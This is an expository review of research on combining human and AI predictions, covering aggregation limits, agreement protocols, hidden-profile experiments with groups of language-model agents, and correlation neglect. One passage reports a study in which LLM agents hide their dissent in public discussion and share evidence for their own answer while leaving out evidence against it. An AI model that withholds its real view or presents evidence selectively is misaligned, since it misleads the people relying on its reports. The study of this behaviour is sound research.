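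The theorem means only that averaging fails in some situation, not that it usually fails. It also depends on how one measures loss. Peng and colleagues note that under squared error, the average probability is never worse than the less accurate party's. In the example with 32 patients, averaging lowers the mean squared error from 0.098 for either party to 0.068, but increases the number of wrong answers from four to six. It moves the ill patients' probabilities closer to the truth overall, but leaves all of them just under 50%.

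### Known accuracy and unknown correlation

A hospital may know exactly how accurate each source is and still not know how their errors are related. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, ask what it should do to get the best result in the worst case. Their example involves patients who are equally likely to have Covid or flu. A treatment has a benefit of 30 for a Covid patient and does harm of 20 to a flu patient. Separate studies have measured two symptoms:

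| | Covid patients | Flu patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have a cough | 90% | 50% |
| Have a fever | 50% | 90% |

Nobody has studied the symptoms together. Treating everyone with a cough gives an average benefit of ½ × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5. Treating everyone without a fever gives 6.5.

If the symptoms were independent among Covid patients and among flu patients, the best rule would be to treat anyone who has a cough or has no fever, for an average benefit of 8.75. But if every Covid patient without a cough had a fever, and every flu patient without a fever had no cough, the same rule would treat 90% of Covid patients and 60% of flu patients, and the average benefit would fall to 7.5. Assuming independence therefore raises the average benefit by 0.25 if the assumption is correct, and can lower it by 1 if it is not.

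De Oliveira and colleagues prove that when the correlation between sources is unknown, and there are two possible states and two actions, no rule has a better worst case than using the best single source and ignoring the rest. So a person who ignores an informative AI may be guarding against an unknown correlation, rather than being lazy or distrustful. Raising the stakes would make a lazy person pay more attention, but would not change the behaviour of someone concerned only with the worst case.

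Using several sources can be safe when there are more actions to choose from. Suppose there is also a flu treatment, with the same benefit for flu patients and the same harm to Covid patients. The hospital can then use coughs to decide on the Covid treatment and fevers to decide on the flu treatment. This guarantees a total benefit of 17, compared with 15 from using either symptom for both decisions. Because the hospital uses each symptom only for the decision it informs best, it doesn't need to know how often the symptoms occur together.

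### Learning how the predictions go together

Peng and colleagues identify two ways around their theorem. One is independence, as with the two flags for a rare disease, but they doubt that anyone can count on it for a person and an AI. The other is to learn the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of the person's prediction, the AI's prediction and the outcome occurs. Alur, Raghavan and Shah's method uses past outcomes this way.

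Learning from past cases works only if future cases follow the same pattern. Byun and Wilder tested this by fitting weights for the human and AI predictions on all topics except one, and then using those weights on the remaining topic. For comparison, they also fitted weights on other cases from the same topic. These are some of the average squared errors for the TESS experiments, in thousandths:

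| Topic | Weights from other topics | Weights from the same topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration attitudes | 2.94 | 0.47 |
| Race and ethnicity | 2.62 | 0.39 |
| Credibility of sexual misconduct claims | 20.46 | 13.28 |
| Agenda setting | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Gender norms | 14.03 | 14.40 |

Borrowed weights worked well for agenda setting and gender norms, but made the error about six times as large for immigration attitudes. The figures for each topic are rough, because the 43 experiments were spread over ten topics. Byun and Wilder also tested whether such failures could be predicted from how closely the human and AI predictions moved together, which a scientist can measure without knowing any outcomes. On TESS, changes in this measure did not consistently predict where the borrowed weights would fail. A scientist starting on a new topic would therefore need to run at least some of the experiments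 before knowing how much weight to give the AI.

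## Sharing information by exchanging predictions and reasons

In the models so far, each party gives one prediction and a rule combines them. A doctor and an AI could instead converse, each revising its prediction after seeing the other's. This might let them pool what they know without sharing all their data, which would help because a doctor can't easily encode a patient's reaction to touch for a model, and no doctor could read the AI's training records.

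### Agreement through repeated predictions

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners can't "agree to disagree". Suppose two people start with the same prior probabilities, see different evidence and update by Bayes' rule. If their predictions are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that they both know them, and so on, the predictions must be equal. Aaronson explains in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that this is true even if neither knows what sort of evidence the other is using.

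In 1982, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described how two parties could reach agreement by taking turns announcing their current predictions, with each updating on the other's latest announcement. If the number of possible states of the world is finite, the process must end in agreement.

For example, suppose 30 of 100 patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis. The AI sees a scan, which shows pattern A or pattern B, and the doctor finds out whether the abdomen is tender. Both know these figures:

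| | Tender | Not tender | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern A | 8 of 20 ill (40%) | 4 of 20 ill (20%) | 12 of 40 ill (30%) |
| Pattern B | 16 of 20 ill (80%) | 2 of 40 ill (5%) | 18 of 60 ill (30%) |
| All | 24 of 40 ill (60%) | 6 of 60 ill (10%) | 30 of 100 ill (30%) |

For a patient with a tender abdomen and pattern B, the conversation goes as follows:

1. The AI predicts 30%. The doctor learns nothing, because the AI would have predicted 30% for either pattern.
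2. The doctor predicts 60%. This reveals that the abdomen is tender, since the doctor would otherwise have predicted 10%.
3. The AI combines tenderness with pattern B and predicts 80%. The doctor can now infer pattern B, because pattern A would have led to 40%.
4. The doctor also predicts 80%.

They reach the prediction they would have made from the full record, although neither mentioned the scan pattern or the tenderness. No rule for combining their first predictions could have done this, because those predictions would also have been 30% and 60% for a tender patient with pattern A, whose true risk is 40%.

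### How long agreement takes

Aaronson asked whether such a conversation might last absurdly long when both sides know a great deal. He proved that two ideal reasoners will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of the order of

1/(δε²)

This limit doesn't depend on how much either side knows, and it has the same form if each message is only two bits long.

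This is because each new prediction takes the previous one into account, so its expected squared error is lower by exactly the average squared gap between the two. In the appendicitis example, the error falls from 0.21 for the AI's first prediction to 0.15 for the doctor's reply and 0.131 for the AI's second prediction. If the gap exceeded ε with probability δ at every step, each message would reduce the expected squared error by at least δε². The error starts no higher than 1, so it would reach zero after at most 1/(δε²) messages.

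The formula gives a worst-case limit of 1,000 messages for predictions to come within 10 percentage points of each other in 90% of cases. The appendicitis example needed only four.

The assumptions are harder to accept than the length of the exchange. Both parties must be honest, share a prior and know what the other might have observed. The appraiser with ten cues needed similar knowledge about the AI's readings. The calculations are also demanding. Aaronson gives a method for reasoners with limited computing power to imitate ideal ones, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, and he calls it impractical.

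Ideal reasoners also respond to each other much more strongly than people do. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and Alice gives them 90%. After telling Bob her estimate, Alice should expect his new one to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she shouldn't expect a small move to 10% or 15%.

### Agreeing without being accurate

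Two parties can agree without pooling any of their information. In the earlier example with two coins, the person and the AI immediately agree on 50% and learn nothing from each other.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) proved in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* that when the parties' signals are substitutes, predictions that agree are also accurate, meaning close to the prediction the parties would make if they shared everything. Their condition is stricter than the earlier definition of substitutes because it requires the signals to remain substitutes whatever part of the information the parties have already revealed.

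The argument is simplest when the two predictions match exactly, so that the doctor knows the AI's prediction. Seeing the AI's data wouldn't change the estimate of an outsider who knew only that prediction, because the prediction already sums up what the data imply. If the signals are substitutes, the data can't be worth more to the doctor than to the outsider, so they are worth nothing to the doctor. This reasoning fails in the coin example because the coins are complements.

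When the predictions match only approximately, the guarantee is weak. If the average squared gap between them is at most 4ε, each party's expected squared distance from the pooled prediction is at most 10ε^(1/3). To guarantee a typical distance of at most 10 percentage points, the typical gap between the two predictions would have to be at most about 0.006 points. The theorem connects agreement to accuracy, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide when to stop a conversation.

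This complicates the argument for different information, because the theorem doesn't cover complements, the signals that gain most from being combined. But its condition is sufficient, not necessary, so exchanging predictions can still work for complements. In the appendicitis example, the scan and the examination were complements because the scan was useful only alongside the examination. Exchanging predictions still worked because the doctor's prediction revealed the tenderness. The exchange fails when neither prediction reveals the information it was based on.

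Ideal reasoners can solve even the coin example by exchanging predictions if one coin is slightly unfair. Suppose the AI's coin lands heads 51% of the time. The person then gives a 49% chance that the coins differ after seeing heads, and 51% after seeing tails, so the AI can tell from the prediction which side the person saw. But a person who rounds to the nearest 10% would say 50% either way, and the AI couldn't tell. With strong complements, real people therefore need to say what they saw as well as what they predict.

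### Calibration instead of perfect rationality

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace the assumption of ideal reasoning with a condition that a party can check against past cases. A person and a model discuss one case after another, taking turns to predict, and learn the outcome of each case once they have agreed. The condition, called "conversation calibration", requires, for example, that 80% of patients have the disease among all the cases in which the doctor has just predicted 60% and the model replies with 80%. Because it depends only on the last two predictions, it is much easier to meet than a condition that depends on the whole conversation.

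Neither party needs a prior. An algorithm can convert any existing model into one that approximately meets the condition with any partner. If the person also meets it, then over enough cases, the two parties' predictions come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of cases. In the cases where they agree this closely, their final predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones, and longer conversations improve accuracy more.

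Doctors may find it easier to name a treatment than to state a probability, and in another version of the protocol the parties exchange only the actions they think best. They agree when each considers the other's choice at most ε worse than its own. The limit is then 1/(εδ) rounds, which is 100 instead of 1,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1.

These results guarantee that predictions improve, but not that they use all the information the two parties hold between them. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the final predictions with the best rule of a chosen type that uses both parties' data. They require that whenever a joint rule of this type beats a constant prediction, some rule using only one party's data also does, if only slightly. Linear rules always meet this condition, because a weighted sum of the doctor's and the AI's observations can't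 correlate with the outcome unless at least one party's part of the sum does.

Over many cases, the two parties can therefore do about as well as the best linear rule on all the data, even though neither sees the other's data. The condition is weaker than the one Frongillo and colleagues use, but the guarantee means little when the best linear rule predicts poorly. For the two coins, no linear rule can improve on predicting 50%, so two parties who keep predicting 50% satisfy the guarantee.

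Collina and colleagues also prove that the conversation is necessary. They give an example in which the best rule for each party alone and the best joint rule are all linear, yet no function of the two initial predictions matches the joint rule. The theorem of Peng and colleagues does not apply to Collina and colleagues' protocol, because the theorem covers only rules that combine two fixed predictions.

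Both papers are theoretical and still assume a lot about the person. A doctor would have to remain calibrated for every combination of the AI's last prediction and the doctor's own reply. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's predictions about a quarter of the right weight, so they would probably not meet this condition. To improve, doctors would need many similar cases with known outcomes, and few have time for even ten rounds of exchange with an AI about one patient.

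Conversation can also spread an AI's mistakes. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models played doctors. Each simulated doctor kept a list of two possible diagnoses and could revise it after every reply from an AI, which offered its own set. The doctors adopted diagnoses they had missed if the AI's set included them. But a set that omitted the true diagnosis could lead a doctor who had listed it to drop it.

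### Facts that nobody mentions

People can exchange reasons as well as predictions, which ought to help when their pieces of information are complements. Stasser and Titus began testing this in 1985 with a task called a hidden profile. Everyone in a group knows the same set of facts, which favour a wrong option, and each member also knows facts that nobody else does. The members can identify the right option only by combining their private facts.

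Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, use a task in which four group members choose where to evacuate people. Everyone knows that West City is across a bridge and has hotels ready, that East Town is through a tunnel and has volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each member also knows one of these facts:

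- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The river level and the dam together rule out the bridge, though neither does alone. The truck and the fire rule out the tunnel in the same way, which leaves North Hill. The private facts are complements, so a member has little reason to think any one of them is worth mentioning.

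On three tasks of this kind, people were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), had already found that groups discussed information that everyone had much more than information that only one member had. These groups were also less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the facts.

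Groups are more likely to discuss a fact that everyone knows than a fact that only one member knows, partly because more people can mention it. If each member of a five-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to all five comes up 83% of the time. People also tend to share facts that support the option they already prefer.

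### Hidden profiles in groups of language models

Li and colleagues built a set of 65 such tasks and tested 15 language models on them. Groups of agents, each running the same model, averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1% in groups. Discussion did not help GPT-5 Nano. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But skill at solving the tasks alone did not reliably predict success in groups.

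To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks:

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

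The agents could use the facts once they had them. But full disclosure is practical only when each side has a few sentences' worth of facts. A doctor who has examined a patient, or an AI trained on millions of records, has too much information to share in full, so the structured exchange is the more useful result. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

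Simpler remedies were less dependable. On three tasks, instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy only to 46.7%. Making one agent in four argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

The researchers made the tasks hard on purpose. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and the researchers kept only those that the model usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without them. The scores therefore show how discussion can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails in ordinary work.

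Agents may also keep their disagreement to themselves. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared the answers agents gave publicly with those they gave in a separate, private query. In their mathematical model, a correct minority can win over a group only if agents hide their dissent less often than

c* = γ/(γ + a)

Here, a is how often an agent that publicly agrees with the majority also privately adopts the majority's answer. The net correction rate γ is how much more often visible dissent moves agents towards the right answer than away from it. If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the limit is 55%.

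As the model predicted, discussion helped less the further a group was above its limit. Agents hid dissent less often when told to answer honestly, and more often when told to value cohesion. Models that reason before answering hid dissent less often, but they more readily adopted the majority's answer privately, and they shared evidence for their own answer while leaving out evidence against it. Switching reasoning off made discussion more useful.

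The limit arises only when each agent sees the answers of at least three others, so it doesn't apply to one person working with one AI. Selective sharing of evidence could still affect such a pair.

### People with an AI in the group

Two experiments gave groups of people a language model as a facilitator. It guided the discussion but had none of the facts, and the results differed:

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
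| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups in the experiment | 281 groups of five | 138 groups of three |
| Right without a facilitator | 31% | 32.6% |
| Right with an AI facilitator | 23% | 56.5% |

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked groups to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had an AI facilitator that prompted quiet members and kept track of pros and cons. These groups mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 facts available to them than groups without a facilitator. Their decisions were no better, with 23% choosing the best city compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

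Many groups had enough information to choose the best city but did not use it. If groups with the AI had counted the good and bad points that their members mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. Their choices depended more on what they had heard about the city that each member's own facts favoured than on what they had heard about the best city.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups chose among three job candidates. An LLM facilitator intervened only when another model judged that it would help, by summarising, prompting a quiet member or arguing for an alternative. Some groups shared one facilitator, and in others each member had a private one. The result was 56.5% under both arrangements. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without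 a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, which was not significantly more than groups without one.

The task may partly explain the better result. Participants knew that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so they only had to count, and they did not all initially favour the same wrong candidate. A group also counted as right only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may come from settling disagreements rather than pooling more facts.

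The AI had no information of its own in either experiment. It did in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025), which put 215 people into 81 teams for a hidden-profile task. Some teams also had a ChatGPT-based member. Teams whose AI had all the facts made more accurate decisions than all-human teams. When the AI had only its own share of the facts, teams did no better than all-human ones, partly because people mistrusted it. An AI with every fact doesn't need to learn anything from its teammates, so the successful teams are not evidence that people and an AI can pool different information by talking.

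## What happens when people count shared evidence twice

An AI's prediction is only partly new to someone who has already studied the same case. An ideal reasoner would work out which part is new, but many people treat the whole prediction as separate evidence. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and it seems to explain why some radiologists became less accurate after seeing CheXpert's predictions.

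### Four computers and three reports

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for this mistake in a laboratory, where they could control which evidence overlapped. They asked 188 people, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. Half the participants saw the four estimates. The other half saw A's estimate and three reports, each giving the average of A's estimate and one other computer's.

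In one task, the container held 10 items and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0:

| | Computer A | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate estimates | 12 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 7.75 |
| Overlapping reports | 12 | 10.5 | 11 | 6 | 9.88 |

Both groups had the same information, because anyone who sees the second row can recover the first. For example, doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives 9. The best estimate was therefore 7.75 for both groups. Averaging the second row gives 9.88, because it gives A's estimate a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly in nine of ten such tasks, each time in the direction expected from double-counting.

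Enke and Zimmermann measured each person's neglect with a number χ:

estimate = correct average + (3/8) × χ × (A's estimate − average of the other three)

Someone who fully undoes the averaging has a χ of 0, and someone who takes the reports at face value has a χ of 1. In the basic version of the experiment, the median was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with separate estimates. In their appendix, Enke and Zimmermann report medians of only 0.24 and 0.39 for two repeats with slightly different procedures, so it is clearer that the bias exists than how large it is. Most people were close to either 0 or 1, which the medians don't show.

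The mistake cost participants about €2.70 each, almost half of what they earned on average for accuracy. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the tasks but didn't reduce the bias, so laziness is a poor explanation.

The bias disappeared when the researchers simplified the task to two computers and one report, although that version was very easy because the report was itself the right answer. When they added two more reports that contained nothing new, the bias returned, even though the right answer needed no extra arithmetic. In another version, people alternated between separate and overlapping estimates and knew which kind they were seeing, which reduced the average χ from 0.54 to 0.29. People could evidently do the arithmetic but often didn't notice that they needed to.

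Participants knew exactly how the computers had produced each report. A doctor rarely knows what evidence an AI's prediction is based on, so overlapping evidence should be harder to notice in a hospital.

Feedback may not be enough to correct the mistake. In related experiments, people used the same kinds of reports to trade assets and learned the true value after every round, but they improved little, if at all. One reason may be that the error has no consistent direction. Double-counting makes estimates follow computer A too closely, which sometimes brings them closer to the true value. In the example above, the container held 10 items, so the naive answer of 9.88 was much closer than the correct answer of 7.75. The same was true of four of the ten tasks.

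### The gain from an AI and the penalty for misusing it

Amin and colleagues prove an identity that separates the value of an AI's information from the damage done by using it badly:

gain from the AI = v(A | H) − penalty for misuse

The gain is the person's expected loss when deciding alone minus their expected loss when deciding with the AI. The marginal value, v(A | H), is the gain an ideal reasoner would get. The AI does harm exactly when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

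One could write such an equation for any loss by defining the penalty as the person's extra loss compared with an ideal reasoner. The theorem also shows how to calculate the penalty for certain losses, including squared error and log loss. With squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the person's estimate and the ideal reasoner's estimate from the same two signals. Someone who ignores the AI has a penalty equal to v(A | H), and so gains nothing.

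### A model of double-counting

To find the penalty for correlation neglect, Amin and colleagues return to their cue model, in which the person and the AI each average some noisy cues about a number Y. The person also has a prior estimate, μ(0), with a precision of τ(0). Someone who believes that the two signals are independent will weight each source by its precision:

estimate = [τ(0) × μ(0) + τ(H) × H + τ(A) × A] / T

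where T = τ(0) + τ(H) + τ(A). This person knows how precise each source is and makes only one mistake, which is to let every shared cue count twice, once through H and once through A. The expected squared error is

loss = 1/T + 2λτ(A)/T²

where λ is the overlap. The first term is the loss that the person expects. The second arises because the errors in H and A are correlated, and it disappears when nothing overlaps.

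Suppose the prior and the person's signal each have a precision of 1, so the person's loss without the AI is 1/2. The overlap is 0.67, meaning that the person already has about two thirds of the AI's evidence. The table shows the expected losses as the AI becomes more precise:

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double-counting | Ideal reasoner with AI | Marginal value | Penalty |
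| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 | 0.073 | 0.036 |

The weakest AI does harm because the penalty for counting shared evidence twice exceeds the AI's marginal value. The person becomes more confident but less accurate, expecting a loss of 1/2.5 = 0.400 when the actual loss is 0.507. With the middle AI, the pair performs better than either does alone. The strongest AI helps the person most, but it would do better without the person.

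Amin and colleagues derive the points at which these changes happen. The AI improves the person's decisions when

τ(A) > (τ(0) + τ(H)) × (2λ − 1)

If the overlap is below 1/2, the right-hand side is negative and any informative AI helps. At an overlap of 0.67, the AI needs a precision above 0.68. The AI alone does better than the assisted person when

2λτ(A) × (τ(0) + τ(A)) > τ(H) × T

which in the example means a precision above 1.10. Complementary performance is possible only between these two points, and the interval shrinks as overlap increases. It vanishes when λ reaches

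1/2 + τ(H) / [2(τ(0) + τ(H))]

which is 0.75 in the example. The best choice therefore changes as follows:

| Overlap | Weak AI | Stronger AI | Strongest AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.50 | Person with AI | Person with AI | AI alone |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
| Above 0.75 | Person alone | AI alone | AI alone |

### How much harm double-counting does

The harm from a single AI is fairly small in this example. At an overlap of 0.67, the person's loss rises by at most about 2%, which happens when the AI's precision is about 0.3. Even an AI that only repeated the person's evidence could raise the loss by no more than 12.5%. The missed benefit is larger. At a precision of 1.3, double counting cancels about half of what the AI could have contributed.

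Consulting several AIs that share the same evidence could be worse than consulting one. Suppose each AI repeats the person's own evidence, which has a precision of 1. Counting one copy as new evidence raises the person's loss from 0.500 to 0.556, and counting three raises it to 0.680. The person then gives far too little weight to the prior, which was as informative as the evidence the AIs repeated.

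In other cases, double-counting does not make the estimate worse. In the earlier example, the appraiser and the AI had ten cues each, five of them shared, and no prior. An appraiser who neglected the overlap would take the midpoint of the two averages, as an ideal reasoner would. Neglecting the overlap does make the estimate worse when the person has a useful prior or one source is more precise than the other, because it then leads to the wrong weights.

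### Does better AI always lead to automation?

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable as AI improves. In their model, a better AI draws more cues from the same pool, so its precision rises while its overlap with the person stays roughly constant. Eventually the AI is precise enough to do best alone. This conclusion depends on two assumptions.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people keep counting shared evidence twice, and they leave to future work the study of people who gradually learn how their information overlaps with the AI's. An ideal reasoner would do better than the AI alone until the AI had all of the person's evidence, at which point the two would tie. At an overlap of 0.67, this happens at a precision of 1/0.67, or about 1.49. Kong and colleagues likewise attribute inevitable automation to people's mistakes rather than to the information itself.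 The trading experiments suggest that experience alone may not correct those mistakes, but showing people where the overlap lies might.

The other assumption is that the AI can obtain enough of the person's evidence. Rearranging the condition for automation shows how much it needs. The shared evidence has a precision of λτ(A), and the AI alone does best only if

λτ(A) > [τ(H)/2] × [1 + τ(H)/(τ(0) + τ(A))]

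The right-hand side is always more than half of τ(H). So an AI that can access less than half of the person's evidence will never do better alone than with the person, even if the person always double-counts. In the example, the AI needs access to 74% of the person's evidence to do better alone.

Suppose half of what a doctor knows comes from talking to the patient and never enters the records. At an overlap of 0.67, the AI's precision could not rise above 0.5/0.67, or about 0.75. That is enough to help the doctor slightly, but well below the 1.10 needed for automation. New sensors or better records could raise this limit, and might also change the overlap. In this model, whether further progress makes the doctor unnecessary therefore depends partly on what evidence the AI can access.

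### Distrust as a partial remedy

Real people also tend to give AI too little weight, which can offset double-counting. In a follow-up to this model, Kong and colleagues consider yes-or-no decisions in which both answers are equally likely beforehand. A person who completely neglects the overlap answers yes if

log(person's odds) + β × log(AI's odds) > 0

where β measures trust. At β = 1, the person gives the AI's odds full weight. A weak AI can then do harm if the overlap is above 1 − β/2, which is 50% with full trust and 75% when β is 0.5.

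Lower trust makes decisions worse when the AI is strong. At an overlap of 50%, the AI alone outperforms a fully trusting person once it has 1.62 times the person's precision, but it needs only 1.41 times to outperform a person with a β of 0.5. Encouraging people to trust an AI fully can therefore help when the AI is strong and do harm when it is weak and mostly repeats what they know.

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a collection of multiple-choice answers on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People first answered alone, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024, and answered again. The analysis covered 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people, whose accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%:

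| | Person with AI | AI alone | Estimated overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% | 13% |

People with GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone (p = 0.002), while the difference for Llama could easily be due to chance. Participants gave the AI only about 28.5% of the ideal weight. The estimated overlap between their evidence and the AI's was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning, so double-counting can't have hurt performance much. The data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap but were not enough to determine how far people allowed for it.

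The researchers then simulated a rule for cases where the person and the AI disagreed. It chose the answer more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, while the real participants did so in 70%. It would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, but it relied on the AI's success rate over as many as 50 attempts at the same question, which a user would not know. With Llama, the rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Kong and colleagues suggest participants had an advantage over the rule because they could read Llama's response and judge its reasoning.

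### Giving private information a fixed weight

People can also give too little weight to information that only they have. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong study a habit they call naive advice weighting. A person averages their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. People who do this follow the algorithm too closely when their private information is valuable, and not closely enough when it isn't.

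For example, suppose a program uses past sales to predict that a shop will sell 100 units each of two products. A manager who has looked at the same sales figures less carefully would guess 80 for each. The manager also knows that the second product will be on promotion, which adds 50 units, and so predicts 130 for it:

| | Manager's prediction | Program's prediction | Midpoint | Program's prediction plus private information |
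| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No promotion | 80 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Promotion | 130 | 100 | 115 | 150 |

If the program has read the past sales correctly, the last column is right for both products. The midpoint is less accurate for the first product because it mixes in the manager's rougher reading of the sales figures. It is too low for the second, partly for the same reason and partly because it includes only half the effect of the promotion. No fixed weight would work for both products, because the right prediction for the first ignores the manager's, while the right prediction for the second is higher than the manager's.

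Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants tended to give the algorithm's prediction a fixed weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This reduced the error by 25%, because people became better at judging when to depart from the algorithm's prediction.

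A third experiment encouraged people to stop averaging and to use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction. The error fell by 34%.

People can also avoid double-counting by starting from the algorithm's prediction and adjusting only for what it left out. But this works only if they know what evidence the algorithm used. If the algorithm had already allowed for the promotion, a manager who added another 50 units for it would be counting it twice.

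## When gathering information takes time or attention

The manager in the last example already knew about the promotion, but doctors often have to find contextual information by opening a patient's record or asking more questions. Under the worth premise, a doctor should look for this information only if it would improve the decision enough to justify the time and attention. AI advice affects this comparison because it changes how much the doctor has left to learn.

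### A history that is no longer worth reading

In the X-ray example at the start, 20 of 100 patients with similar opacities had cancer, and reading their histories reduced the total loss from 80 to 50. Suppose reading one history adds 0.2 to the loss, a fifth of the loss from a needless follow-up. Reading all 100 adds 20 but prevents a loss of 30, so the radiologist should read them.

Now suppose a calibrated AI analyses the images first. It gives 40 of the patients a 5% chance of cancer and the other 60 a 30% chance, and a cough is equally strong evidence in both groups. A history would then reduce the expected loss by only 0.025 per patient in the first group and 0.15 in the second. Neither is worth 0.2, so the radiologist stops reading histories, follows up everyone in the second group and sends the first group home:

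| | Histories, no AI | AI, no histories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needless follow-ups | 32 | 42 |
| Missed cancers | 2 | 2 |
| Loss from decisions | 50 | 60 |
| Cost of reading | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 60 |

The radiologist is better off with the AI, because the total, which includes the effort of reading, falls from 70 to 60. The patients are worse off, because ten more of them have a needless follow-up and the number of missed cancers stays the same. Yet the radiologist reasoned correctly. When reading takes effort, free information still can't worsen an ideal decision-maker's total, but it can worsen the decisions themselves.

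### Choosing how much to learn

A radiologist can also skim a history or look up a single fact in it. Economists model such choices as rational inattention, an approach that goes back to a 2003 paper by Christopher Sims. In these models, people decide how much to learn by weighing better decisions against the time, attention or money that learning takes. One example, from Columbia University lecture slides, is asking a mechanic to look at a used car, which makes the buyer less likely to end up with a bad one but takes time and money.

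The usual measure of what someone has left to learn is entropy. For a yes-or-no state with probability p, it is

entropy(p) = −p log(p) − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at 50% and zero when the person is certain. The cost of learning is then

cost = k × (entropy before − average entropy after)

where k is higher for someone who is tired, busy or working from badly organised records.

If a correct answer is worth 1, the best plan has a simple form. The person studies a case until the probability of disease reaches an upper or a lower limit, then stops and answers. If the probability starts outside the limits, the person answers without studying the case at all. The upper limit is

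e^(1/k) / (e^(1/k) + 1)

and the lower limit is 1 minus that. With a k of 0.46 the limits are 90% and 10%, and with a k of 0.91 they are 75% and 25%.

### More accurate, with more false alarms

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2023) extends this model with a machine that assesses part of the evidence without error. A negative result rules out the disease. A positive result makes it more likely, and the person then decides how much to study the remaining evidence.

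Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill. The machine clears 600 healthy patients and flags the other 400, half of whom are ill. The formulas of Boyacı and colleagues then give these results for two people, one who can pay attention cheaply (k = 0.46) and one for whom it is costly (k = 0.91):

| Per 1,000 patients | Cheap attention, alone | Cheap attention, with machine | Costly attention, alone | Costly attention, with machine |
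| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms | 12.5 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Missed cases | 87.5 | 20 | 200 | 50 |
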